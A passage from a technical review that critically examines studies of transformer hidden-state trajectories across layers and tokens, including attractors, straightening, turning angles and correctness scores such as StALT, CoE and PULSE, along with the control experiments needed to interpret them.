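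In their controls, random strings of tokens also formed a bundle, close to that of real text but separable from it at every layer, so bundling doesn't require meaningful input. The common movement does depend on training. With random weights, the paths ran in nearly parallel straight lines and the variance rule failed. When only the last 12 layers had random weights, the paths stopped after layer 12 and spread slightly around that point.

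The cloud of states widens with each layer, even though the paths stay in a bundle. The bundle looks narrow because the distance the paths all travel together is large compared with the differences between them.

### One matrix for every layer

If every layer applied the same rule, the layer axis would be autonomous and questions about its long-run behaviour would at least make sense. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, test a version of this idea. They look for a single matrix A such that

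h(t, l+1) ≈ A h(t, l)

at every depth. Koopman theory, which gives the paper its name, describes nonlinear systems by linear rules acting on functions of the state. Here the functions are simply the state's coordinates. Kayal and Dashti used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and fitted a separate matrix for each subject in seven Qwen and Llama models.

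In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the average error was 18% of the length of the next state. The fit varies greatly with depth:

| Transition | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

Most of the 0.99 comes from the old state that each layer carries over. If a layer changes the state by 10% of its length, predicting no change already explains 99% of the variance on this scale. Kayal and Dashti compared the matrix with this no-change prediction on five subjects. The error was 0.190 with the matrix and 0.245 with no change, so the matrix removed 22% of the error.

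Each prediction also starts from the true state at the previous layer, so errors cannot accumulate. The test therefore doesn't show that applying A thirty times would reproduce thirty layers, which would be necessary to infer the model's long-run behaviour from A.

The matrices are more useful for comparing topics. From each one, Kayal and Dashti extracted the 50 directions that contributed most to the paths. When they split each subject's questions in half, the directions from one half matched those from the other half of the same subject in 97% of cases. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. They did not check whether these comparisons would work as well using each subject's average hidden state, which can be calculated without modelling dynamics.

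### How small disturbances pass through a layer

A matrix fitted to many states describes how typical states change, but whether a column recovers from a small push depends on each layer's Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in h(t, l−1) on h(t, l). In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, again for the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, they also computed them using the model's weights from before training.

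A matrix's eigenvectors are the directions it stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales them. A pair of complex eigenvalues means the matrix rotates a plane while scaling it. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in such pairs, which the paper takes as a sign that layers route information through rotations. But a random matrix of this size also has nearly 99% complex eigenvalues, since only about 51 of the 4,096 are real.

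In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues are larger than 1 in size, and the other directions shrink. For many matrices, however, eigenvalues predict poorly what happens over a few steps. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so repeating it eventually shrinks every vector. Yet (0, 1) first becomes (10, 0.5), and its length stays above 1 until the eighth step. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not at right angles can behave this way and are called non-normal. Llama's early and middle layers are strongly non-normal, and the model uses each layer only once, so the eventual shrinking may never happen.

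The product of several layers' Jacobians describes how a disturbance changes as it passes through them. Fernando and Guitchounts summarize this product by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that contribute to the output. In Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to 42 after, so training accounts for much of the narrowing.

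They conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive, but their measure, effective rank, doesn't quite show that. If a product multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves another unchanged, its effective rank is only 1.06, although neither direction has shrunk. When they removed the non-normal part of every Jacobian but kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank in Llama rose from 7.1 to 45.4. That non-normal part also increases the size of the product by several orders of magnitude. The narrowing therefore occurs alongside strong amplification in a few directions, which is the opposite of what an attractor would produce.

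This also explains why different studies can report different numbers of dimensions without contradicting each other. Two dimensions are enough to draw a curve, 256 preserve GPT-2's predictions, and seven describe where small disturbances to Llama mostly end up.

The Jacobians have two limitations that matter here:

- Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on the last token's state alone, without the rest of the text. In a real forward pass, a disturbance also changes the query and therefore what attention reads from earlier columns. Their calculation leaves this effect out.
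- The eigenvalues describe an average over 1,000 passages, which can exaggerate contraction. Suppose a layer turns some direction by 90 degrees one way for half of the passages and the other way for the rest. It never shortens anything, but the average of the two turns is zero.

Aubry and colleagues had computed Jacobians with the text in place, leaving out the old state each layer carries over. In trained models, different layers tended to respond most strongly to the same input directions and to write to the same output directions. Untrained models lacked this similarity, and models with more of it scored higher on benchmarks. In Llama, by contrast, the 2026 study found that the main output directions of one layer matched the main input directions of the next no better than chance. Both results can be true if all layers read from one set of directions and write to another, since the layers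 would then resemble each other without feeding directly into each other.

### Moving a state off its path

Fernando and Guitchounts tested recovery more directly in their 2025 paper. They found the two directions in which Llama's states varied most and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, across the plane of those directions. They turned each point into a full state by setting all the other directions to their average values. They inserted these states at several depths while the model processed a single prompt, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and tracked them over the next 12 readings, or six layers.

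The original paper and the later conference version by Fernando and Guitchounts describe the outcome differently:

| State inserted at | Original paper | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | often ends far from the normal path | pulled towards its original position |
| Layer 7 | recovers | pulled towards its original position |
| Layers 15 and 23 | recovers | moves systematically, but not back |
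| Layer 31 | ends even further away | moves systematically, but not back |

The two accounts agree on recovery only at layer 7. Layer 31 is the last layer, so a state inserted there has almost no chance to return. The conference version calls the result preliminary.

Even at layer 7, the return could have several causes. The inserted states have lost everything specific to the prompt in 4,094 of the 4,096 directions, so they are unlike any state the model normally produces. A return within the plotted plane also doesn't show that the whole state has returned. According to the description, the new states replaced the input to attention. If the old state still entered the running sum, the path would return immediately for that reason alone. If the columns for the earlier tokens were intact, attention could also restore the state by copying the missing information from them.

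Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found another possible cause in the same model. They compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, updates from neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, but updates from layers further apart did not. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

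To test whether a layer reacts to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of the earlier layer's update. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar in its place, particularly in early layers. The response changed almost linearly between these extremes.

The next layer's response also depends on the direction of the update. Patrawala and colleagues analysed this response for the strongest components of the update. For many components, it was close to −1 times the component, which nearly cancels it. For others, it was about +0.5 times the component. If the first layer writes (1, 1), the next might add −1 to the first coordinate and 0.5 to the second, leaving (0, 1.5). A disturbance would then disappear within one layer along the first direction and grow by half along the second.

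Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, using more of the context, removes the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation. In OLMo 7B, the opposing updates were absent 5% of the way through training but visible by 21%, so the architecture alone doesn't produce them. This is good evidence for a learned, local form of correction, which doesn't require the whole path to approach an endpoint.

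### Is there an attractor in the column?

Strictly, a standard language model has no attractor along the layer axis, because the hidden state at each token position passes through a few dozen different layers once and then stops. The last state is not a limit, since there is no next layer to keep it in place or move it away. The clustering theorems do describe an attractor, but they assume that one layer is repeated forever. Models built to reuse their layers also come closer to the definition than standard models do.

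The strongest evidence for attractors comes from image models. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. They trained a model that repeats just two blocks to reproduce the state at every layer of Meta's DINOv2. It kept 96% of DINOv2's image-classification accuracy. Swapping layers within one phase of the original network left accuracy intact, but swapping them between phases destroyed it. So within a phase, the update rule is close to autonomous, meaning that it depends little on the layer. The researchers also found that the directions of the states converge to regions that depend on what the image shows, and that paths correct themselves after small disturbances.

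Their claim is about direction, and the directions of two states can converge through the layers even if the distance between the states doesn't shrink. Suppose a state is (10, 0) and a disturbed copy is (10, 5). If the remaining layers add (90, 0) to both, they end at (100, 0) and (100, 5). The gap is still 5, but the angle between the states has fallen from 27 degrees to 3. If the layers had also doubled the gap, the angle would still have fallen to 6 degrees, even though the finite-time Lyapunov exponent would be positive. Because states in trained language models grow so much, we should expect a falling angle or a rising cosine similarity even where layers don't correct errors.

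The angle still matters because Llama normalizes the state before using it. A disturbance that turns the state by only 3 degrees has little influence on later computation, whatever its length, so a model can be robust to a disturbance that never shrinks.

A claim of contraction over a stated range of layers avoids these problems. It has to specify where the disturbance enters, where it is measured, what kind it is, and whether the measure is distance or angle. In language models, the strongest evidence is for contraction over the shortest range. In the first two thirds of several trained models, a layer cancels, along particular directions, part of what the previous layer added. For longer ranges, the Jacobians suggest that disturbances end up in a few directions and that some of them grow considerably.

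Comparison with an untrained model shows whether a longer contraction is learned, and measuring distance as well as angle distinguishes the contraction from growth of the state. The paths for all prompts lie in one bundle, so a displaced state may rejoin the bundle without returning to its own path. A third control therefore checks whether the model's final prediction is again the one for the original prompt or only a typical one.

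## Measurements of the path across tokens

Each step along a row of the grid moves to another token, which changes the hidden state. Neighbouring states in a row don't influence each other directly, so the shape of the path must have other sources, which could include what the model computes, the order of the words, or the way a researcher selects and compares the states. Separating these possibilities changes the interpretation of several published results.

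### The angle between successive steps

The most common measurement uses three neighbouring states at one layer. Write v(t, l) = h(t+1, l) − h(t, l) for the token step that starts at position t. The turning angle is

angle(t, l) = arccos( v(t, l) · v(t+1, l) / ( ‖v(t, l)‖ ‖v(t+1, l)‖ ) ).

At 0 degrees the path continues straight ahead, at 90 it turns sideways, and at 180 it doubles back.

Unrelated states give an average turning angle of 120 degrees, rather than the 90 one might expect. In a space with very many dimensions, randomly chosen points are all about equally far apart, so any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle. A path from the first corner to the second and on to the third turns by about 120 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is −0.5. The path seems to zigzag because the two steps share the middle point, so the first step moves towards whatever is unusual about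 that point and the second moves away from it.

For states that do resemble each other, the average cosine is roughly

−1/2 + (r₁ − r₂) / ( 2(1 − r₁) ),

where r₁ is the correlation between neighbouring states and r₂ the correlation between states two tokens apart. If all the states in a text share something, such as its topic, r₁ and r₂ rise equally and the angle stays at 120 degrees. It falls below 120 only if states one token apart are more alike than states two tokens apart.

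### A zigzag in reasoning text

*The Geometry of Thought* computes this cosine for more than 25,000 final-layer paths, taken from the answers of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to legal, scientific, mathematical and programming tasks. The average cosine is between −0.40 and −0.42, an angle of about 114 degrees, in all eight combinations of subject and model. The paper calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and the feedforward networks push the state in opposing directions.

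That explanation applies to the path through layers, where attention and feedforward networks alternate, but every point on the path across tokens comes after the same final layer. The paper also uses a cosine of 0 as its reference because a random walk would give that value. Each step of a random walk starts where the last one ended, whereas final-layer states aren't computed from one another. Unrelated points are a better comparison and give a cosine of −0.5, so the paths in the paper zigzag slightly less than unrelated points would. Correlations of r₁ = 0.2 between adjacent states and r₂ = 0.04 between states two tokens apart would be enough to produce a cosine of −0.40.

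Token identity alone could account for most of the effect. A final-layer state has to favour a particular next token, and successive tokens are usually quite different, so the path would turn back at nearly every step even if each state depended only on the next token. To test this, a researcher could replace each state with the average state for the same next token and compute the cosine again. If it is still about −0.4, the rest of the context contributes little to the angle.

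The paper's main result has a similar problem. For legal tasks, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variance falls from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, a drop the paper calls "crystallization". But the paper calculates this number only from the first state of each path, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated any reasoning. The value 501 also appears for mathematics in both models, which suggests that something in the calculation limits the number.

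A second measure takes the direction from each path's first state to its last and compares these directions across paths. For law, their agreement rises from 0.72 to 0.94. This measure also depends on the tokens. Every prompt ends with the same chat formatting, and many answers presumably end with the same end-of-text marker, so the paths could share a direction regardless of the reasoning in between.

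### Straightening in the middle layers

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, took the turning angle from research on vision. Neuroscientists had proposed that the visual system turns the complicated path of a video into a straighter one, so that it can predict what comes next by continuing the line. Hosseini and Fedorenko asked whether language models do the same with sentences. They averaged the angle over each of 8,408 sentences and compared layers:

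straightening at layer l = average angle at layer 1 − average angle at layer l.

Each angle is measured within a single layer, but straightening compares different layers, so it involves both tokens and layers. It does not measure whether a single token's path through the layers is straight. The baseline is the output of the first layer, which already includes some context, rather than the embeddings.

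In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average angle fell by about 10 degrees from the early to the middle layers and then partly recovered. An untrained copy showed no systematic change, so the effect comes from training and not from the architecture alone. Larger models straightened sentences more, while a small model trained on a million words hardly straightened them.

The straightening is small. The angle between consecutive token steps starts near 120 degrees and is still about 110 in the middle layers. With steps of equal length and an angle of 110 degrees, predicting the next state by repeating the last step would give 2.7 times the squared error of predicting no change. Repeating the last step is the better guess only when the angle is below 60 degrees. Linear extrapolation is therefore a poor way to predict the full hidden state, although the path could be much straighter in a few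 directions that matter for prediction.

Hosseini and Fedorenko also compared human sentences with model-generated continuations. They gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each sentence and generated seven more by greedy decoding. From about layer 7, the generated versions had straighter paths than the originals. They consider this perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis, but the two versions contain different words. In their example, "He is a" continues as "young pup and will learn over" in the original and "very good player, he is a" in the generated text, which repeats its own opening. The model computes the same hidden states whether it generates a text or reads it, so the difference in straightness comes from the different words.

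A better way to separate the text's effect from the model's is to keep the words the same and change what the model can learn about them. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 27B. In 600 ordinary passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25 and diminished when they shuffled the tokens. They then assigned 36 common words at random to the squares of a six-by-six grid and generated sequences by walking from square to neighbouring square. Because the words were placed at random, the model could learn which were neighbours only from the sequence. Five-word test walks were straighter near the end of a 1,024-token sequence than near its start. The straightening at the end must therefore reflect something the model had learned from the context.

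The straightening need not reflect extrapolation. If the hidden states come to represent positions on the grid, the states for words one step apart will be more alike than those for words two steps apart, and the formula above then gives a smaller angle. Hosseini and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between straightening and the scores the model gave to neighbouring words, but they computed it across five context lengths, and both quantities grew with length.

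Results on other tasks limit the claim further. In a series of examples such as "Q: Latvia" and "A: Riga", the path across the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example, but the path across the answers did not, even though the analysis included only cases where the model got the final answer right. With riddles, the path across the answers became less straight after eight examples. Straightening seems to occur when text continues predictably, and a model can solve a task without it.

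### Does the angle affect the prediction?

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) relates the angle to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper turns over the last few tokens correlated with higher entropy, most clearly in the middle layers. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the angle accounts for at most roughly 2% of the variation in entropy.

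To look for a causal link, King and colleagues shifted one state in a middle layer by a fifth of the length of a token step, ran the layers above it, and measured how the angle and the entropy changed. They repeated this 300 times for each token. The two changes were not reliably related when the shifts were in random directions or along the directions in which states vary most overall. But when the shifts stayed within the plane of the last two token steps, sharper turns went with higher entropy.

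This shows that some directions matter more than others, but not that the model responds to the angle. Within that plane, a shift that straightens the path adds some of the previous token's state and subtracts some of the state before that. This change in content could make the prediction more certain, and the angle would change along with it. The effect also passes through the later layers at the altered token's position, since King and colleagues kept all the other states at that layer fixed.

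In a third experiment, they trained 12-layer models with a penalty on sharp turns in two middle layers. The models became slightly more confident, but their prediction error on new text stayed about the same. If straighter paths made the next token easier to predict, one would expect the error to fall. However, these models were small and trained on only 100 million tokens.

Sentence structure also affects the angle. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on a set of English stories and measured turning along both axes. At the last word of a sentence, the path across tokens and the path up the layers both became straighter, then returned to normal. The direction of the hidden state changed most at the first word of the next sentence. A difference in average angle between two sets of texts could therefore reflect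 a difference in sentence length. He and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured properties of sentence endings may contribute, and full stops are an obvious candidate.

### Extrapolation and human reading times

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, uses the path to study people. For each word of a text, he fits a straight line to the three previous states at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 and continues it by one step. The predicted state is

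ĥ(t) = 4/3 · h(t−1) + 1/3 · h(t−2) − 2/3 · h(t−3),

and the extrapolation error is the distance between ĥ(t) and the actual state. Barenholtz compared these errors with about 845,000 reading times from 181 people, who had read ten stories one word at a time.

The standard predictor of reading time is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Extrapolation error was almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.044). Compared with words that were low on both measures, words high only in surprisal took about 4% longer to read, and words high only in extrapolation error took about 0.8% longer. The effect of extrapolation error is small, but the error measured in two Pythia models also improved predictions of reading time.

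It is less clear that readers are responding to a change of direction. In GPT-2, longer steps between tokens were associated with faster reading, and larger extrapolation errors with slower reading. Barenholtz takes this as evidence that direction matters rather than distance, but in Pythia the two associations had the same sign. The predictable words with large errors included many connectives, such as "and", "as" and "that". His analysis controls for word length and frequency but not for word class, which may explain part of the effect.

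Barenholtz also measures how well the path keeps its direction, using the absolute value of the cosine between the fitted line and the next token step. At layer 6 the average is 0.44, which he compares with 0.029 for random vectors in 768 dimensions. That baseline is too low, because the line and the step share a state. With a window of three states, the fitted line is parallel to the step from h(t−3) to h(t−1), and the next token step starts at h(t−1). For unrelated states, the expected value is 0.50 with a window of three and 0.45 with a window of five. Barenholtz found 0.44 and 0.39. The high scores are not evidence that the path keeps its direction, because unrelated states would produce such values by turning back, and the measure ignores the sign. For the step one word later, which shares no state with the line, the score falls to 0.10.

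At the final layer, the score is still 0.54 three words later, which Barenholtz describes as persistent direction. A few dominant coordinates could also produce a high score. For example, in one dimension, any two steps have an absolute cosine of 1, even if the path jumps back and forth.

The reading-time result doesn't depend on these scores. Barenholtz does not claim that GPT-2 follows its own path. He writes that the model "recomputes from full context at every position", while people, whose memory is limited, may rely on where the last few words were heading. His description of the model fits its architecture, except that the model uses a cache.

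### One state per sentence

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, study much longer steps. They record one final-layer state at each sentence boundary in step-by-step answers from eight models. This gives about 9,800 paths with 40,000 moves between sentences, or around four moves per path. They describe each move as a systematic drift plus noise:

h(next) = h + V( M_z Vᵀh + b_z ) + noise_z.

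The 40 directions in the matrix V capture about half of the variance. The variable z is one of four hidden regimes, each with its own matrix M, offset b and amount of noise. The regime can change from one sentence to the next. A single linear rule for all moves explained about 51% of the variance in the next state, while the version with four regimes explained 68% on new paths. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together.

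Recording one state per sentence removes all movement within sentences. It also removes some of the variation between words, because every state comes from a similar place in its sentence. Averaging the states in a sentence would remove more of this variation, because the parts specific to single words would partly cancel out and the order of the states would no longer matter. Carson and Reisizadeh sample rather than average, so each state still contains whatever is specific to its token. They also discard steps in which the state barely changed.

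They justify the longer step by reporting that moves between sentences are orders of magnitude larger than token steps. This cannot be true for sentences of ordinary length if both are measured in the same units. A path of 25 token steps can end at most 25 times the average step length from its start, and it gets that far only if it never turns. With angles near 114 degrees, it would end much closer.

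The drift itself could arise without any dynamics. Suppose each state is the sum of a fixed part, set by the model and the question, and a random part that is new for every sentence. If the fixed part makes up 71% of the variance, a linear rule can explain about half of the variance in the next state, close to what Carson and Reisizadeh found. The best rule multiplies the current state's distance from the average by 0.71, so it appears to pull every state towards the average, as an attractor would. This apparent pull is regression to the mean, and it would remain if the sentences were put in a different order.

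The regimes may also have a simpler explanation. The eight models have hidden states of different sizes, so clusters in the pooled data may separate models or tasks instead of phases of reasoning. Refitting the rule after shuffling the recorded states within each answer would show how much of the 51% depends on their order.

### Prompt states and generated states

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compare a model's hidden states over the prompt with those over the answer it writes in the same run. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, without the images, and asked it to imagine each scene. They then checked whether two captions had similar final-layer states when a vision model represented the corresponding images as similar. A score of 1 would mean that the two models' patterns of similarity match perfectly.

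The states scored 0.184 when averaged over the prompt and 0.410 when averaged over 128 generated tokens, which was higher than the score at any single position. Averaging didn't help with the prompt, where early states can't contain information about later words.

Averaging over layers gave no such benefit and did only about as well as the best single layer. A token's states at different layers share most of a running sum, so they largely repeat each other, whereas states at different tokens contribute different information. However, the average over tokens doesn't depend on their order, so it describes the set of states, not the path through them.

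The score at each position follows the order of the text, and it changed in recognizable phases as Qwen3 wrote a general introduction, repeated the prompt, recalled relevant facts and described the scene. To test whether the phases came from the text, Wang and colleagues had OLMo3-7B read Qwen3's text and Qwen3 read OLMo3-7B's. The phases disappeared in both cases even though the text was unchanged, so they depend on which model reads it.

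The text still affects the overall score. OLMo3's states scored higher on Qwen3's answers than on its own, and Qwen3's scores declined over the later parts of OLMo3's answers. One of those answers incorrectly placed a Dublin power station in Canada.

Another experiment shows that the state depends on more than the current token. Wang and colleagues switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer. The score rose sharply during this phrase, which contains nothing about the scene, so the information must have come from the prompt through attention.

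A teacher-forced pass over the same text would reproduce the generated states, so these results don't show that the states are special because the model generated them. The two groups differ in their words and in how much context precedes those words.

### Controls for token-axis paths

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table lists six such changes and what it would mean if an effect remained after each.

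| Control | What stays the same | If the effect remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the recorded states | The set of points | It doesn't depend on the path |
| Measure at the embedding layer | The text | Token identity is enough |
| Shuffle the tokens, then run the model | The model and the words used | It doesn't need meaningful word order |
| Use an untrained model | The text and the architecture | It isn't learned |
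| Have another trained model read the text | The text | It isn't specific to one model |
| Use human text under teacher forcing | The model | It doesn't need text the model wrote |

Shuffling the recorded states always brings the average cosine close to −0.5, so that value is the baseline for any claim about zigzags or smoothness. Shuffling the tokens before running the model changes the states themselves. It also makes the text almost impossible to predict, so any difference from the original text could come from the lost grammar or from the model's uncertainty.

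Greedy decoding favours common words and repetition, so a fair comparison would pair each generated passage with a human-written one of similar length, subject and average surprisal. If the generated passages still have straighter paths, their predictability cannot fully explain the difference.

The embedding layer is the easiest of these baselines to obtain, since it needs no extra run. In models that don't add a position vector there, every occurrence of a token is the same point. A text that repeats a sentence therefore traces a closed loop at layer 0, before the model has computed anything, so recurrence plots or fractal dimensions from higher layers need to be compared with those from layer 0.

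## Predicting correct answers from movement along either axis

Measurements on the two axes are hard to compare directly because steps and angles have different baselines on each. Researchers can instead compare how well they predict whether an answer is correct. If correct and incorrect answers leave different paths, a number computed from the path should help to tell them apart. Studies on both axes have tested this, usually reporting the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, since reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

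### Both kinds of step in the same answers

Furuya and Tanimura measured layer steps and token steps in the same answers. They first tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such training. Both models answered mathematics problems and questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each layer and each relative position in the text, they subtracted the average step in incorrect answers from the average step in correct ones.

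In the reasoning model, both kinds of step tended to be longer in correct answers, mostly near the end. The difference in token steps appeared across many upper layers, but the difference in layer steps appeared at only a few depths. It was largest in subjects such as mathematics and physics and much smaller in history and law. Llama showed little difference on either axis.

Furuya and Tanimura combine the two axes in a score called StALT, for "spatiotemporal amplitude of latent transition". At each token, a softmax over the layer steps gives every layer a weight:

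w(t, l) = e^(layer step(t, l)/τ) / Σ_k e^(layer step(t, k)/τ)

StALT = average over t of Σ_l w(t, l) · token step(t, l)

The score is therefore an average token step that gives more weight to layers where the state moves a long way. The constant τ is normally 1, and the score needs no training.

They tested StALT on five reasoning models and two other models. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), and the science and non-science parts of MMLU-Pro. The table shows the AUROCs from their appendix, averaged over these five benchmarks. "Reversed StALT" takes the weights from token steps and the distances from layer steps. The last row shows the result of predicting that shorter answers are correct.

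| | Three Qwen3 models | SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b | Two non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer steps** | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| **Token steps** | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| **StALT** | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| **Reversed StALT** | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| **Shorter answer** | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Token steps predict correctness better than layer steps in the Qwen3 models, but not in the other two reasoning models, where neither type of step does much better than guessing. The advantage of the token axis may therefore be specific to the Qwen3 family.

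The reversed score is weaker on average but still informative. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, its AUROC was 0.21, and flipping its sign gives 0.79, close to StALT's 0.84. With gpt-oss-20b, the reversed score beat StALT on three of the five benchmarks. These results make it hard to argue that correct reasoning generally consists of movement across tokens, with the layers only indicating where to look.

Answer length predicts correctness about as well as StALT in Qwen3 and better elsewhere. To test whether StALT merely reflects length, Furuya and Tanimura sorted Qwen3-4B's answers to MATH-500 into groups of similar length. StALT still predicted correctness within the groups, which suggests that it captures something besides length. However, the test covers only one model and one benchmark, and lengths still vary somewhat within each group.

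### What the layer weights do

The softmax in StALT puts nearly all the weight on one layer. If the two longest layer steps at a token are 50 and 60, the longer one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. Furuya and Tanimura varied τ from almost 0 to 10, and the AUROCs of the Qwen3 models on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond barely changed, as expected if a single layer dominates at every token. In these models, StALT is practically the length of the token step at the layer with the longest layer step.

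Layer steps often grow with depth, so the chosen layer could be the same late layer throughout. If so, the plain token step at that layer would work equally well, and layer steps would only serve to choose the layer. Choosing a layer sometimes helps. When all layers are weighted equally, the AUROC on MATH-500 falls from 0.74 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B but stays at 0.69 for Qwen3-4B. SmolLM3-3B is more sensitive to τ, and its AUROC falls from 0.72 at τ = 1 to 0.44 at τ = 10.

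Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a sign of internal reasoning, and they tried to vary how much reasoning Qwen3-4B had to do. On mathematics problems, turning on long-form reasoning raised both StALT and accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, StALT was highest with long-form reasoning turned off, even though accuracy was lower. When they included part of a worked solution in the prompt, accuracy rose while StALT fell among both correct and incorrect answers. StALT therefore isn't a general measure of accuracy. These changes also alter the words the model writes, and token steps depend heavily on which words are adjacent, so a change in StALT doesn't necessarily reflect a change in reasoning.

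### Scores from the layer axis

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, had earlier proposed a score that uses only the layer axis. At each layer, they average the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer. This reduces the grid to a single path with one point per layer, which they call a chain of embedding. Their simpler score is

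CoE-R = average over l of [ M(l)/M_total − A(l)/A_total ],

where M(l) and A(l) are the distance and the angle between neighbouring points, and M_total and A_total are the same quantities for the first and last points. The first part is large when the path takes a long detour. A second version, CoE-C, combines each distance and angle as a complex number to limit the influence of extreme values.

In Qwen2-7B, correct answers had longer detours and smaller changes of angle in all four areas tested. Wang and colleagues compare the detours to slow, deliberate thought in people, but later tests by Furuya and Tanimura make that comparison doubtful. On MATH-500, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.72 for SmolLM3-3B, but 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, where incorrect answers got the higher scores. The score is still informative for Qwen3-8B, but users need labelled answers to know whether a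 high score indicates a correct or an incorrect answer, and the method was meant to avoid labels.

Averaging over tokens may contribute to these reversals. Averaging over a longer answer cancels out more of the differences between individual tokens, so the averaged path can change shape with length even if each token's path keeps the same shape. The score could then relate to correctness in the same way that length does in a given model.

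*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies similar measurements to single steps of written reasoning, such as one numbered point in an answer to a medical question. The researchers average the hidden states within a step at each layer, then calculate the distances and angles between neighbouring layers, relative to the total change. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gives 36 numbers from the middle and later layers. Instead of adding up these numbers, the researchers train a small neural network to learn which patterns go with factual errors. The training data are reasoning steps from 1,173 questions, labelled by a GPT model, and two graduate students checked some of the labels.

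The method, called PULSE, had an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B on new medical questions, compared with 0.66 and 0.60 for CoE-C. ReProbe, a classifier that uses the hidden states themselves, scored 0.74 for both models on the same questions. On biology questions, PULSE scored 0.73 for Qwen and 0.79 for Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.74 for ReProbe. Distances and angles evidently retain much of the useful information in the hidden states. With only about 4,300 labelled steps available, a classifier that uses a short list of numbers is also less likely to learn peculiarities of its training questions.

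Zhao and colleagues describe the paths of incorrect steps as more volatile than those of correct steps, and their plots still showed the difference when they compared steps of similar length and layout. But Wang and colleagues found that the paths of correct answers took longer detours than those of incorrect ones. The two studies use different units of text and different models, but together they don't support a general rule that correct reasoning follows a smoother path up the layers.

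PULSE is useful even without such a rule. When PULSE flagged a probable error, the system looked up relevant facts and rewrote the step. On one set of medical exam questions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 84% with about two lookups per question. Looking up facts at every step raised it to 88% but took about seven lookups per question.

### Movement without location

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, also tried choosing between possible answers to a question using simple summaries of the layer path, including step length, acceleration, curvature and total distance. Step length worked best, but no measure was consistently as accurate as choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

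They therefore kept the whole update vectors rather than just their lengths. They put the updates in a single sequence, token by token, with each token's layers in order, and trained a recurrent network to recognize sequences that came from correct answers. Each update is a step between layers, but the network also combines information across tokens, so the method doesn't test the layer axis alone.

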